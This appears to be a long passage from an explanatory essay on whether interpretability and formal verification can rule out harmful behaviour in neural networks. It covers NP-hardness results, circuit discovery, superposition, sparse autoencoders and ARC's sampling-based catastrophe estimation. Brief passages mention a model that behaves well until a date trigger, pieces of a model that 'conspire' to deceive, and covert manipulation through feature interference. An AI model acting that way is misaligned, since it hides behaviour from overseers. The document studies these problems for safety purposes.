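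The same example supports the weak claim. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies the solution. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. Unfortunately for safety, the answer that is quick to check is "yes, some input produces harmful advice." A single forward pass on that input confirms it, whereas a proof that no such input exists may be extremely long.

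### Proving what a network will never do

Guy Katz and colleagues used clause neurons like those in the SAT network above to prove in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks of ReLU neurons is NP-complete. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) puts the universal question in mathematical form as a general verification problem. The verifier is given a network, a condition that describes the permitted inputs and a condition that describes unsafe outputs, and must determine whether any permitted input leads to an unsafe output.

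The result applies to networks built from ReLUs and to conditions written as linear inequalities, such as "input 3 is between 0 and 1". It describes the worst case over all such networks, and it rules out an efficient general method only if NP-complete problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe.

The proof also has to handle inputs that can be fractions, not just 0s and 1s. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes the literals in each clause of the SAT network add up to 1.5, so every clause value is 1 and the network outputs 1 even if the formula has no solution. Two extra neurons per variable prevent this. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) equals 1 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a verifier can require that sum to be 1 for every variable.

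*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) traces the difficulty to the activation functions. The rest of the network consists of linear formulas, which standard software handles easily. A ReLU returns its input when it is on and zero when it is off, so it is also linear once its state is known. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, far too many to examine one by one.

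The Reluplex algorithm puts off these choices. It solves the linear part first and temporarily allows a ReLU to have an output that does not match its input, such as an output of 3 for an input of −2. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex can often safely disregard many of the ReLUs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) reports that the algorithm may need some splits to guarantee that it finishes, but in many cases needs none.

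Katz and colleagues tried the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its networks each have five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs, making them about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. Some of the properties covered large regions of encounters, including all those in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The method could prove that a property held for every input in such a region, which testing cannot do.

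Later verifiers handle larger networks. Hadad and colleagues use α-β-CROWN, which they describe as the state of the art, on image networks standard in verification research. The program computes upper and lower limits for each layer, much as the engineer did for her neurons. If the limits are too loose to settle the problem, it divides the problem into cases. Verifiers of this type can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but a language model with 100 billion is far larger.

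Whether a network can be checked depends on the permitted inputs as well as its size. A typical property to check in an image network is that changing each pixel's brightness by less than 1% never alters the label of one particular photograph. This property covers infinitely many images, but they all look the same to a person, and it doesn't cover a different photograph. For a language model, the permitted inputs would have to include prompts with nothing in common, and the verifier would still lack a checkable definition of "harmful advice".

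### Finding an explanation is also hard

People can get answers from a verifier without necessarily understanding the network. Perhaps researchers could find the important circuits first and reason about those instead. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined how hard the search is. They studied networks with only MLP layers and treated any subset of neurons as a possible circuit.

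One of their problems is to find, for a given network and a single input, a circuit within a size limit that gives the same output as the whole network when the remaining neurons contribute nothing. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe contains harder problems than NP does. Checking a proposed circuit on one input only takes running it and the network once each, but checking it on every input may require a search through the inputs.

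The shortest conceivable explanation of the SAT network is "the output is always 0". That explanation would pass a billion random tests, but checking whether it is correct means deciding whether the formula has a solution. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between one input and all inputs partly accounts for "interpretability illusions", in which an explanation agrees with a network on a dataset and fails elsewhere.

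They also found that the problem remains hard for shallow networks, and even when a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one is acceptable. None of the five kinds of approximation they considered, including methods that may occasionally give a wrong answer, makes the search for the smallest circuit tractable. These results are also worst-case and depend on widely held but unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

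Adolfi and colleagues show how to do an easier task, which is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the network's behavior on a given input and contains at least one neuron that it cannot do without. Their method lists the neurons and removes them from the top. The behavior is intact when none are removed and gone when all are, so at some point in the list removing one more neuron must break it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a neuron in about nine checks for a network of 421 neurons. However, the circuit may also include any number of neurons that do nothing useful. They argue that a popular automated method for finding circuits, which removes components one by one, is suited to this easier problem, and that this explains why it can give interesting results on some tasks and unreliable ones on others.

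Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to check whether a network and a proposed circuit, given the same input, can differ in output by more than a set amount anywhere in a region of inputs. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling, while the verified circuits came with a proof for the whole region. The regions surround chosen examples, so the proof does not extend to every input.

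One of their examples shows that a network can have more than one correct circuit. A toy network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. It combines six parts by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1. One part computes x₂ alone. Two others, which compute x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", also give x₂ when combined. Both circuits match the network on all four input combinations, but they share no parts. A researcher who finds one circuit for harmful advice therefore can't assume it is the only one.

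### Programs that conceal how they work

Cryptography offers a more general reason to accept the weak claim. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, reports in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that most cryptographers believe any program, including a neural network, can be disguised so that no efficient method of reading its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. For such a network, the strong claim would be true in practice, because having the weights would be no better than being allowed to run them. ARC calls ordinary analysis of the weights "hopeless in the worst case" and hopes to get around the problem by watching the network as it trains.

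This belief is about what is possible and gives no reason to think that ordinary training disguises anything. It does mean that any method of reading weights must depend on some property of the network beyond the availability of its weights. Anyone who bases a safety claim on such a method should state what that property is.

### Whether trained networks are easier

Defenders of interpretability can reply that trained networks are not worst cases. A hardness result means that every efficient method fails on some networks, but those may not include the networks people use. The SAT network gives this reply some support, since solvers can usually solve formulas with 100 variables and 420 clauses easily.

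But typical cases can be hard too. If the ratio of clauses to variables in a random formula stays near the point where solutions run out, roughly 4.27, the work of showing that a typical formula has no solution grows exponentially with its size. Solvers generally can't complete such proofs for formulas with a thousand variables. The formulas that engineers use to check chip designs can have a million variables and still be manageable, because their variables interact in regular patterns that solvers can exploit. Whether a network has structure that some method can use therefore matters more than whether it is typical of its kind.

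The evidence about trained networks is mixed. Reluplex could avoid most of the possible splits on the trained ACAS Xu networks, but those networks are tiny, with five inputs each. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They note that existing search methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary or fail to match the network. This evidence is indirect, because the poor results may be due to the methods rather than the difficulty of the networks.

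We can also expect some questions about capable networks to be hard, even if nobody designed the weights to make them so. Suppose training has produced a language model that can reliably check whether a setting of variables satisfies a list of clauses. Suppose also that we permit only prompts containing one fixed list of 4,300 clauses over a thousand variables, followed by a proposed setting. Deciding whether any permitted prompt makes the model answer "yes, all the clauses hold" then requires solving a satisfiability problem, even if the model's mechanism for checking clauses is simple and easy to find. So the reply that trained networks are not worst cases may hold for some questions about a model but not others.

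### Asking whether the mechanism is there

A second reply is that safety may not require answering the universal question. It may be enough to know whether the network contains a mechanism for harmful advice. This is easy to check in the SAT network. The output neuron computes ReLU(1 − number of failed clauses), so a reader can see from its weights that it is built to output 1 when no clause fails. This check requires reading 421 parameters, without searching through inputs.

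The answer is the same whether or not the formula has a solution. If it has none, the mechanism exists but can never activate, like a line of code that no run of a program reaches. A developer who rejects every network with such a mechanism will therefore reject some harmless ones. She may accept this, since deleting the output neuron is much easier than solving the formula and guarantees that no input produces a 1.

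When the answer is no, reading the weights can also settle the question for every input. If the output neuron's constant were 0 instead of 1, the neuron would compute ReLU(−number of failed clauses), which is 0 for every input. If all 420 weights attached to the 57th variable are zero, that variable cannot affect the network's output on any of its 2^100 inputs.

The reply works so well here because each neuron has a known, exact meaning and the network can output 1 only through one neuron. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition removes the first advantage, and the toy network with two separate circuits lacks the second. In a disguised network, the presence question would be as hard to answer as the universal one.

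How hard it is to check for a mechanism also depends on how the mechanism is defined. A reader can look for "a neuron that activates when no clause fails" because that phrase describes a part by its weights. "A part that produces harmful advice on some input" describes a part by its effects, so a reader must find out whether the formula has a solution to know whether the SAT network has such a part. Presence questions are easier only when the mechanism is defined by its weights, so someone has to know in advance what harmful mechanisms look like.

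Deletion is harder in a language model as well, because its features for deception also serve harmless tasks, such as summarizing the novel about the swindler. The SAT network's output neuron has only one use, so removing it affects nothing else.

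## The reply that the mechanisms are too many

One person could label the SAT network by hand in a day or two because each of its 421 neurons has a single function. A large language model has far more neurons, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. Some critics accept that people could understand any one mechanism in such a model but think that there are too many to go through, and that studying weights instead of inputs only replaces one endless list with another. Most of the enormous numbers they can cite count possible explanations of a network, and the weights can hold far fewer mechanisms.

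### More features than dimensions

In a layer of two neurons, the two activations mark a point on a plane, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 drawn from the origin. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies in the direction of its arrow. Two features at right angles don't affect each other's readings, but no third arrow in the plane can be at right angles to both.

Three arrows in the plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent features A, B and C. If only A is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the readings for B and C are both −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so all three are correct. If A and B are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The plane can therefore hold three features as long as they rarely occur together, which is a simple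 example of superposition.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that developed arrangements of this kind. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, networks without a ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. Networks with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but stored more than five as the features became rarer. At first, they did this by giving two features exactly opposite arrows.

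A space with more dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose each direction is a list of 1,000 numbers, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is the average of the products of their matching entries, and it is 0 for a right angle. Each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the products mostly cancel, and the cosine is typically about 0.03 in size. By a standard bound, the chance that it exceeds 0.2 in size is at most 2e^(−20), or about 4 in a billion.

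A set of 22,000 such directions contains about 242 million pairs, and on average fewer than one of them will overlap by more than 0.2. Some set of 22,000 directions must therefore have no such pair. The same argument shows that n dimensions have room for at least e^(nε²/4) directions with no two overlapping by more than ε. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this bound, so with the limit still at 0.2, it is 485 million directions in 2,000 dimensions and 2.4 × 10^17 in 4,000. A layer of 4,000 neurons therefore has room for more nearly separate features than anyone could list.

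### Circuits and combinations that might exist

Counting possible circuits gives even larger numbers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as a graph with about 32,000 connections between parts such as attention heads and MLP layers. If any subset of the connections could be a circuit, there are 2^32,000 candidates, or about 10^9,633, which is more than the square of the number of possible 1,000-token prompts.

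Nobody has to go through all the mechanisms by hand, because an algorithm can do the search. For example, Conmy and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number greater than 17. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from a similar prompt whose first year doesn't rule out any completion. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The search takes at most about 32,000 tests. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which other researchers had already found by hand.

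Testing connections one by one can produce a circuit that works but leaves out another route that also works. If either of two connections can carry a behavior, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other makes up for the loss, and then has to keep the other. Testing them in the opposite order would have given a different circuit. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results, and they describe ACDC as not robust because it fails at some settings.

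There are also very many combinations of features. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few of them. In 2024 Anthropic trained one with 34 million dictionary entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Those entries form about 5.8 × 10^14 pairs and 6.6 × 10^21 triples. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would finish the pairs in a week but need about 200,000 years for the triples.

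Even the starting figure is uncertain. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) puts the number of interpretable features found in that model at about 12 million and quotes the model's developers' view that the list was probably "orders of magnitude short".

### What the weights have room for

The critics' counts of subgraphs and feature pairs measure how many hypotheses a researcher could propose. A trained model must contain fewer mechanisms than that, because its weights have to specify them all. Similarly, a town of 1,000 people contains 499,500 possible couples but at most 500 married ones, and a registrar can find them by asking each resident. The number of possible couples doesn't determine how many marriages there are or how long it takes to find them. The critics' large numbers therefore don't show that a model contains many mechanisms.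 Even a few mechanisms can be hard to find, though, since Adolfi and colleagues showed that the search for just one smallest circuit can be intractable.

Adler and Shavit made the limit precise for one kind of task. Suppose a network receives 1,000 features, each on or off, and must compute 100,000 new ones, each of which is on when both features in a particular pair of the old ones are on. Specifying which pair goes with each new feature takes about 1.9 million bits. Different choices of pairs need different weights, so an architecture that can handle any choice needs at least 1.9 million bits of weights for nearly all of them. They extended the argument to networks that make some errors.

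In general, they find that computing m features in superposition takes on the order of m log m parameters. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 4,000 neurons that is about 1.3 million, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. The same layer has room for 10^17 nearly separate directions, so a network can represent far more features than it can compute.

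This result may not fully apply to a real network. The 1.9 million bits specify the order of the new features as well as the pairs. If the order doesn't matter, about 360,000 bits are enough, or fewer than 4 per feature instead of 19. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their limits are looser in this case, and that their theory covers on-or-off features of which only a few are active at once. The limit is also only an upper bound. *Compressed Computation*, a 2025 study of a similar task, reports that its own toy model does not come close to it because the model has more parameters than it needs.

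More importantly, the argument applies to pairs chosen arbitrarily. A rule such as "combine each feature with its neighbor" takes one line to state, whether it produces a hundred new features or a billion. The weights therefore limit how many mechanisms can vary independently, but not how many features someone could count. This helps the case for coverage, since a researcher who understands the rule doesn't need to list the features it produces.

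The limit depends on how many bits of information the weights actually hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on random strings, which can only be memorized because they have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They measured the information a trained model had stored by calculating how many bits it would save in compressing the strings. As the amount of data increased, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the equivalent of about 35,700 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

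Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a different family of transformers trained on random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. Storage per parameter evidently depends on the model, the data and the training. Morris and colleagues call their result a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best weights, so the only firm upper limit is the size of the weight file.

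At 3.6 bits each, the weights of the model with 100 billion parameters would store 360 billion bits. If each mechanism is a link between two entries of a 34-million-entry dictionary, those bits could specify an arbitrary set of about 22 billion links, or one in 26,000 of the possible pairs. The whole file of 1.6 trillion bits could specify about 117 billion links, or one in 5,000. These figures only indicate the scale, because real mechanisms are not all links between pairs and much of a model's storage may go to facts.

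There are therefore far fewer mechanisms than prompts, but a person who read one link a second would still need about 700 years to read 22 billion. Shared rules may shorten the task. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more ordinary text than the models could memorize, the models stored less about individual passages and more about general patterns.

### One network with thousands of explanations

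A harder objection is that the list may not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, or 45,543 in all.

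A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we treat activations of 1 or more as "on", the neuron computes "or". If we treat only 2 as "on", it computes "and". Both labels fit every activation. The researchers kept a label only if they could also label the later neurons consistently, but many combinations of labels passed.

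They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that might carry it out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether both gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms for "exclusive or" and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect leveled off after four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

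"Exclusive or" is an unusually weak test of an explanation, because the explanation has to fit little more than four basic inputs. A circuit in a language model has to fit many more. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why it would. The conflicting labels are also less troubling than their number suggests. People who disagree about whether a neuron computes "or" or "and" still agree that its activation is 0, 1 or 2, and in this example the ambiguity arises only when they simplify those values to "on" and "off". Keeping the exact values does not settle which of the 85 circuits is the right one, because the circuits are different parts of the network and each of them works alone.

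The circuit that researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few pictures of crocodiles with equally good ones can change the circuit that a search finds for "crocodile". To prevent this, they run the search on many random subsets of the examples, keep the parts that nearly always appear, discard those that almost never do, and leave the rest undecided. By their formula, if each run drops each example with probability 0.9 and a decision needs more than 95% agreement, any five additions, removals or replacements will leave the decisions unchanged, with high statistical confidence. On language tasks, their circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than circuits from ordinary searches and were at least as accurate. The method makes a circuit reproducible, but another circuit that does the same job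 may still exist.

### Dictionaries without basic units

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested dictionaries of different sizes for two language models, GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

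One test for completeness is to insert entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary reproduces the model's activations more accurately with a new entry, that entry supplied something the dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and so was each larger one tested against a dictionary bigger than itself.

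To test whether entries could be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the directions, so many entries may contain something that the parts don't capture.

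Leask and colleagues use an example to explain why larger dictionaries combine features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary can describe every colored shape with six entries, one for each color and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training penalizes a dictionary for using many entries at once, and a blue square activates two entries in the six-entry dictionary but only one in the nine-entry dictionary. Training may therefore favor the larger dictionary even though it adds no information. With ten properties of ten values each, the choice would be between 100 entries and 10 billion. So a count of features can depend as much on the dictionary as on the network.

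Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. They did not test the largest dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

A longer dictionary would still miss anything a network does without representing it as a feature. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but it does not show that they represent everything that way, or that each direction has a meaning people would recognize. A program that repeats a step ten times, for example, needs a counter whose value corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who tried to learn the counter's meaning from the inputs that activate it would probably fail, though its role in the program is simple.

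Some behavior may have no explicit representation. A chess program may prefer a move because it has searched through thousands of later positions, without recording a reason for the choice. A bacterium behaves as if it aimed to reproduce, although it has no representation of that aim. A language model might similarly mislead people through many small tendencies that have no "deception" feature in common. Researchers can still find examples of features that matter, but this possibility undermines the plan, suggested by Elhage and colleagues, of listing every feature and concluding that a dangerous one is absent.

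### Features that act together

Even a perfect list of features would not be enough to predict how they act together, because their effects on a neuron's output do not add up. If one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2, the ReLU outputs 3 with the first alone, 0 with the second alone and 1 with both. A researcher therefore also has to know which features affect the same neurons.

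*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) offers a way to measure this. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary for several layers of a model at once. For each input and each neuron, the researchers identify the dominant feature, which contributes most to the neuron's input. They then measure how much every other feature disturbs it:

interaction = |feature's strength × its weight into the neuron| × size of the neuron's output weights

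The full formula also divides by a scaling constant. If a feature has strength 2 and a weight of 0.3 into the neuron, it contributes 0.6, and if the neuron's output weights have size 0.5, the interaction is 0.3. The measure comes from a method for proving how well a model performs. If the neuron's output is predicted from the dominant feature alone, the error is at most the total size of the other features' contributions. In the example with 3 and −2, the prediction is 3 and the true output is 1, so the error is 2, the size of the omitted contribution. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas it grows exponentially for a standard alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index.

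The researchers applied it to a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, using a dictionary of 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron, so predictions based on one feature at a time would often be badly wrong. They then trained new dictionaries with a penalty for interactions. The dominant feature's share rose to 60% while the dictionaries reproduced the model's activations almost as accurately, and to 92% when the researchers accepted 25% more error. In one test on a middle layer, they deleted every feature except the dominant one at each neuron. An ordinary dictionary kept 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%.

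Interactions also fell into recognizable groups. The 1,536 features have about 1.2 million possible pairs, but an algorithm sorted the features by how strongly they interacted into 73 clusters, including one for key objects in a sentence. A language model shown descriptions of a few features from a cluster could pick out another member from five candidates 66% of the time. If the clusters were equal in size and did not affect one another, researchers would have only about 15,000 pairs to examine. The paper does not show that the clusters are independent, and features with unrelated meanings can still interfere. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that such interference is not random, recurs in different models and can be used to manipulate a model covertly.

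The researchers averaged the interactions over text they ran through the model. A feature that is weak in ordinary stories may be strong on an unusual prompt, and the interactions will then be larger. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives an explicit formula only for MLP layers, and its proof method yields no useful bound for a whole model. So the penalty makes a network easier to describe on familiar inputs, but the results do not yet cover unfamiliar ones.

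### Coverage without a single true list

Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer can rely on either. Similarly, any one of several explanations of a network can support a safety claim, provided that it accounts for the entire computation and holds for every permitted input.

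Suppose one team divides a model into colors and shapes, another divides it into colored shapes, and both prove an upper limit on the score the model can give to a harmful answer. If the first team's limit is 8 and the second's is 5, both are correct. The true maximum is at most 5, and the second team has found a more useful description. Having many valid descriptions can be an advantage, as the penalized dictionaries suggest, because researchers can look for one that makes the proof easier. Non-uniqueness therefore undermines any claim to have found the one true list of mechanisms, but it doesn't prevent researchers from achieving coverage.

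It does make presence questions harder to answer. A dictionary with three colors and three shapes has no entry for "blue square", yet a network it describes perfectly may respond to blue squares in a special way. Researchers therefore can't infer from the missing entry how the network behaves. To conclude that a mechanism for harmful advice is absent, they would have to rule out every combination of entries that could produce such advice.

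After disabling a mechanism, such as one of the 85 circuits in the "exclusive or" network, a researcher would still have to examine what the remaining network can do.

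## The view that an algorithm can do the covering

A person would take 700 years to read the 22 billion links, but a computer reading a billion a second would take 22 seconds. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) therefore drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. It proposes explanations in a formal language, which may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use them to estimate how the network behaves.

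Any explanation that yields accurate estimates will do, but Paul Christiano (2026), who leads ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC seeks an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding. As networks grow, the group expects to use more computation without dropping detail.

ARC wants to use the estimates in training. Developers would build a catastrophe detector, a program that marks each of a model's outputs as 1 (catastrophic) or 0. The average mark over a distribution of inputs is the probability of catastrophe on that distribution. The developers would then search for distributions that raise this probability and train the model to lower it. Sampling is too slow for this when catastrophes are rare, since almost every sample gives 0.

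### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Estimating this probability directly by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about a million runs, or 3 million in all.

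The 3 million runs give only a rough figure, because a million runs find a one-in-a-million condition once on average and miss it 37% of the time. Doing 300 million runs would usually put each probability within about 10% of its true value, and that is still a negligible fraction of 10^18.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that triggers all three at once. Each condition still holds on about one input in a million, but the probability of catastrophe is now about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. Three million runs would have a 99.7% chance of missing the phrase, so never seeing the conditions occur together is not a good reason to multiply their probabilities. The explanation has to use the network's structure to show that the conditions are independent, and ARC expects real networks to have far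 more complicated structure than this example.

### What counts as mechanistic

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the structure of the network. The group has no formal definition, but it gives a contrasting example. An estimator, the algorithm that produces the estimate, receives a network with n-bit inputs and an explanation that suggests an average output of 0 but is otherwise uninformative. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time.

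Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2^n, because the output has been shown to be 1 on only 100 inputs and there is no known structural reason to expect the same on the others. With 100-bit inputs, that is about 8 × 10^−29. If the network outputs 1 on every input, the true average is 1, and the estimate is off by almost the largest possible amount. ARC believes that a short explanation of the network's behavior would then exist, and that an estimator given this explanation could correctly return 1.

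In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes the fault that the rule is meant to exclude. Someone who generalizes from samples assumes that whatever produced the results also operates on untested inputs, without finding out what it is. That assumption would fail for a model that behaves well until it sees evidence that the year is 2032.

The rule allows random choices. ARC illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores +1 and every other number scores −1, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, with three factors, scores −1. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have an even count, their scores add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average score of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can use the same 1,000 numbers, but it draws no conclusion from them about the rest. It may start from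 the presumption that scores are evenly split and unrelated, and so divide 40 by 2^30, which gives about 0.00000004.

Such an estimate isn't a proof. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out in the long run, but not that they are unrelated in the way the estimate presumes. ARC accepts such presumptions as starting points, and expects that whenever one fails, someone could give an argument that corrects it.

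A small circuit shows how a correction works. It outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, and each input is independently 1 half the time. The output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. Each condition is true 1/4 of the time, so an estimator that assumes the two are independent multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. They are not independent, because both use x₂. An explanation that records this shared input lets the estimator get 1/8 without running the circuit.

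The ban on generalizing also applies inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume they are correlated on other inputs. ARC adds that the analysis must break the model into pieces that are simple and also cannot "conspire", because deception would lie in how the pieces interact, even if each were harmless alone. This requirement addresses the problem of the clown's photograph, in which two individually harmless neurons together caused an error, but it makes a suitable decomposition harder to find.

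### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right explanation. In symbols, M is the architecture, θ the parameters, and M_θ the resulting network, which for safety purposes includes the catastrophe detector. The explanation is π, the estimator is G, and ε is a tolerance, with smaller values demanding more accuracy. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, such that for every ε the estimate is mechanistic and:

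length of π ≤ O(|θ|)

running time of G ≤ O(Time(M_θ) / ε²)

(G's estimate − true average output)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The O means "up to a constant multiple", so the explanation may be several times as long as the list of parameters but may not grow faster than the list. Time(M_θ) is the time for one run of the network. The other two conditions come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the expected squared error is 0.000025 and the typical error is half a percentage point. The estimator must be at least that accurate in about the time those runs take.

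Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other conditions on average. The reason to believe the full version is what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that when a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely by a simple argument, there is a structural reason for it. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs in one of 40,320 ways. With many more bits, there are so many possible arrangements that a random circuit would almost never leave every input unchanged. If a circuit does, ARC expects an explanation, such as a second half that undoes the first.

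Similarly, suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. *Competing with sampling* considers a case in which only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49% figure, which is an accident with no structure behind it. The estimator computes that figure by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings, about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs.

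This case also shows why ARC claims only to match sampling. Knowing the structure brings only a modest gain when much of the behavior is accidental. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half of the settings and counts the rest as evenly split. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling.

Matching sampling would be of little use for rare catastrophes. When the probability is 10^−18 and ε is 0.01, an estimator that always returns 0 meets the error condition, because sampling would almost certainly return 0 as well. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The principle itself does not imply this, so the plan's value for safety depends on that hope being right.

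### Questions the explanation can't anticipate

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole. The explanation could simply contain the true average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, a context c, and asking for the average output over x in that context. The context is random, and the explanation must be the same for all contexts. For a medical model, c might be a patient's record and x the patient's question. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 contexts, so a table of answers would be far longer than the parameters. The error condition in the version that ARC endorses is:

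average over c of (G's estimate for c − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance

ARC can't demand accuracy in every context, because some networks could treat c as a program and run it on x. The explanation is fixed before anyone chooses c, so the estimator would have to predict the behavior of any program without an explanation specific to it. Averaging over contexts avoids this demand but weakens the guarantee, since the estimator can still be badly wrong in a rare context, and an attacker who could choose the context would look for it. With ε at 0.01 and an average variance of 0.25, an estimator could return 0 when the truth is 1 in one context out of 40,000 and still meet the condition, provided it was exactly right in all the others.

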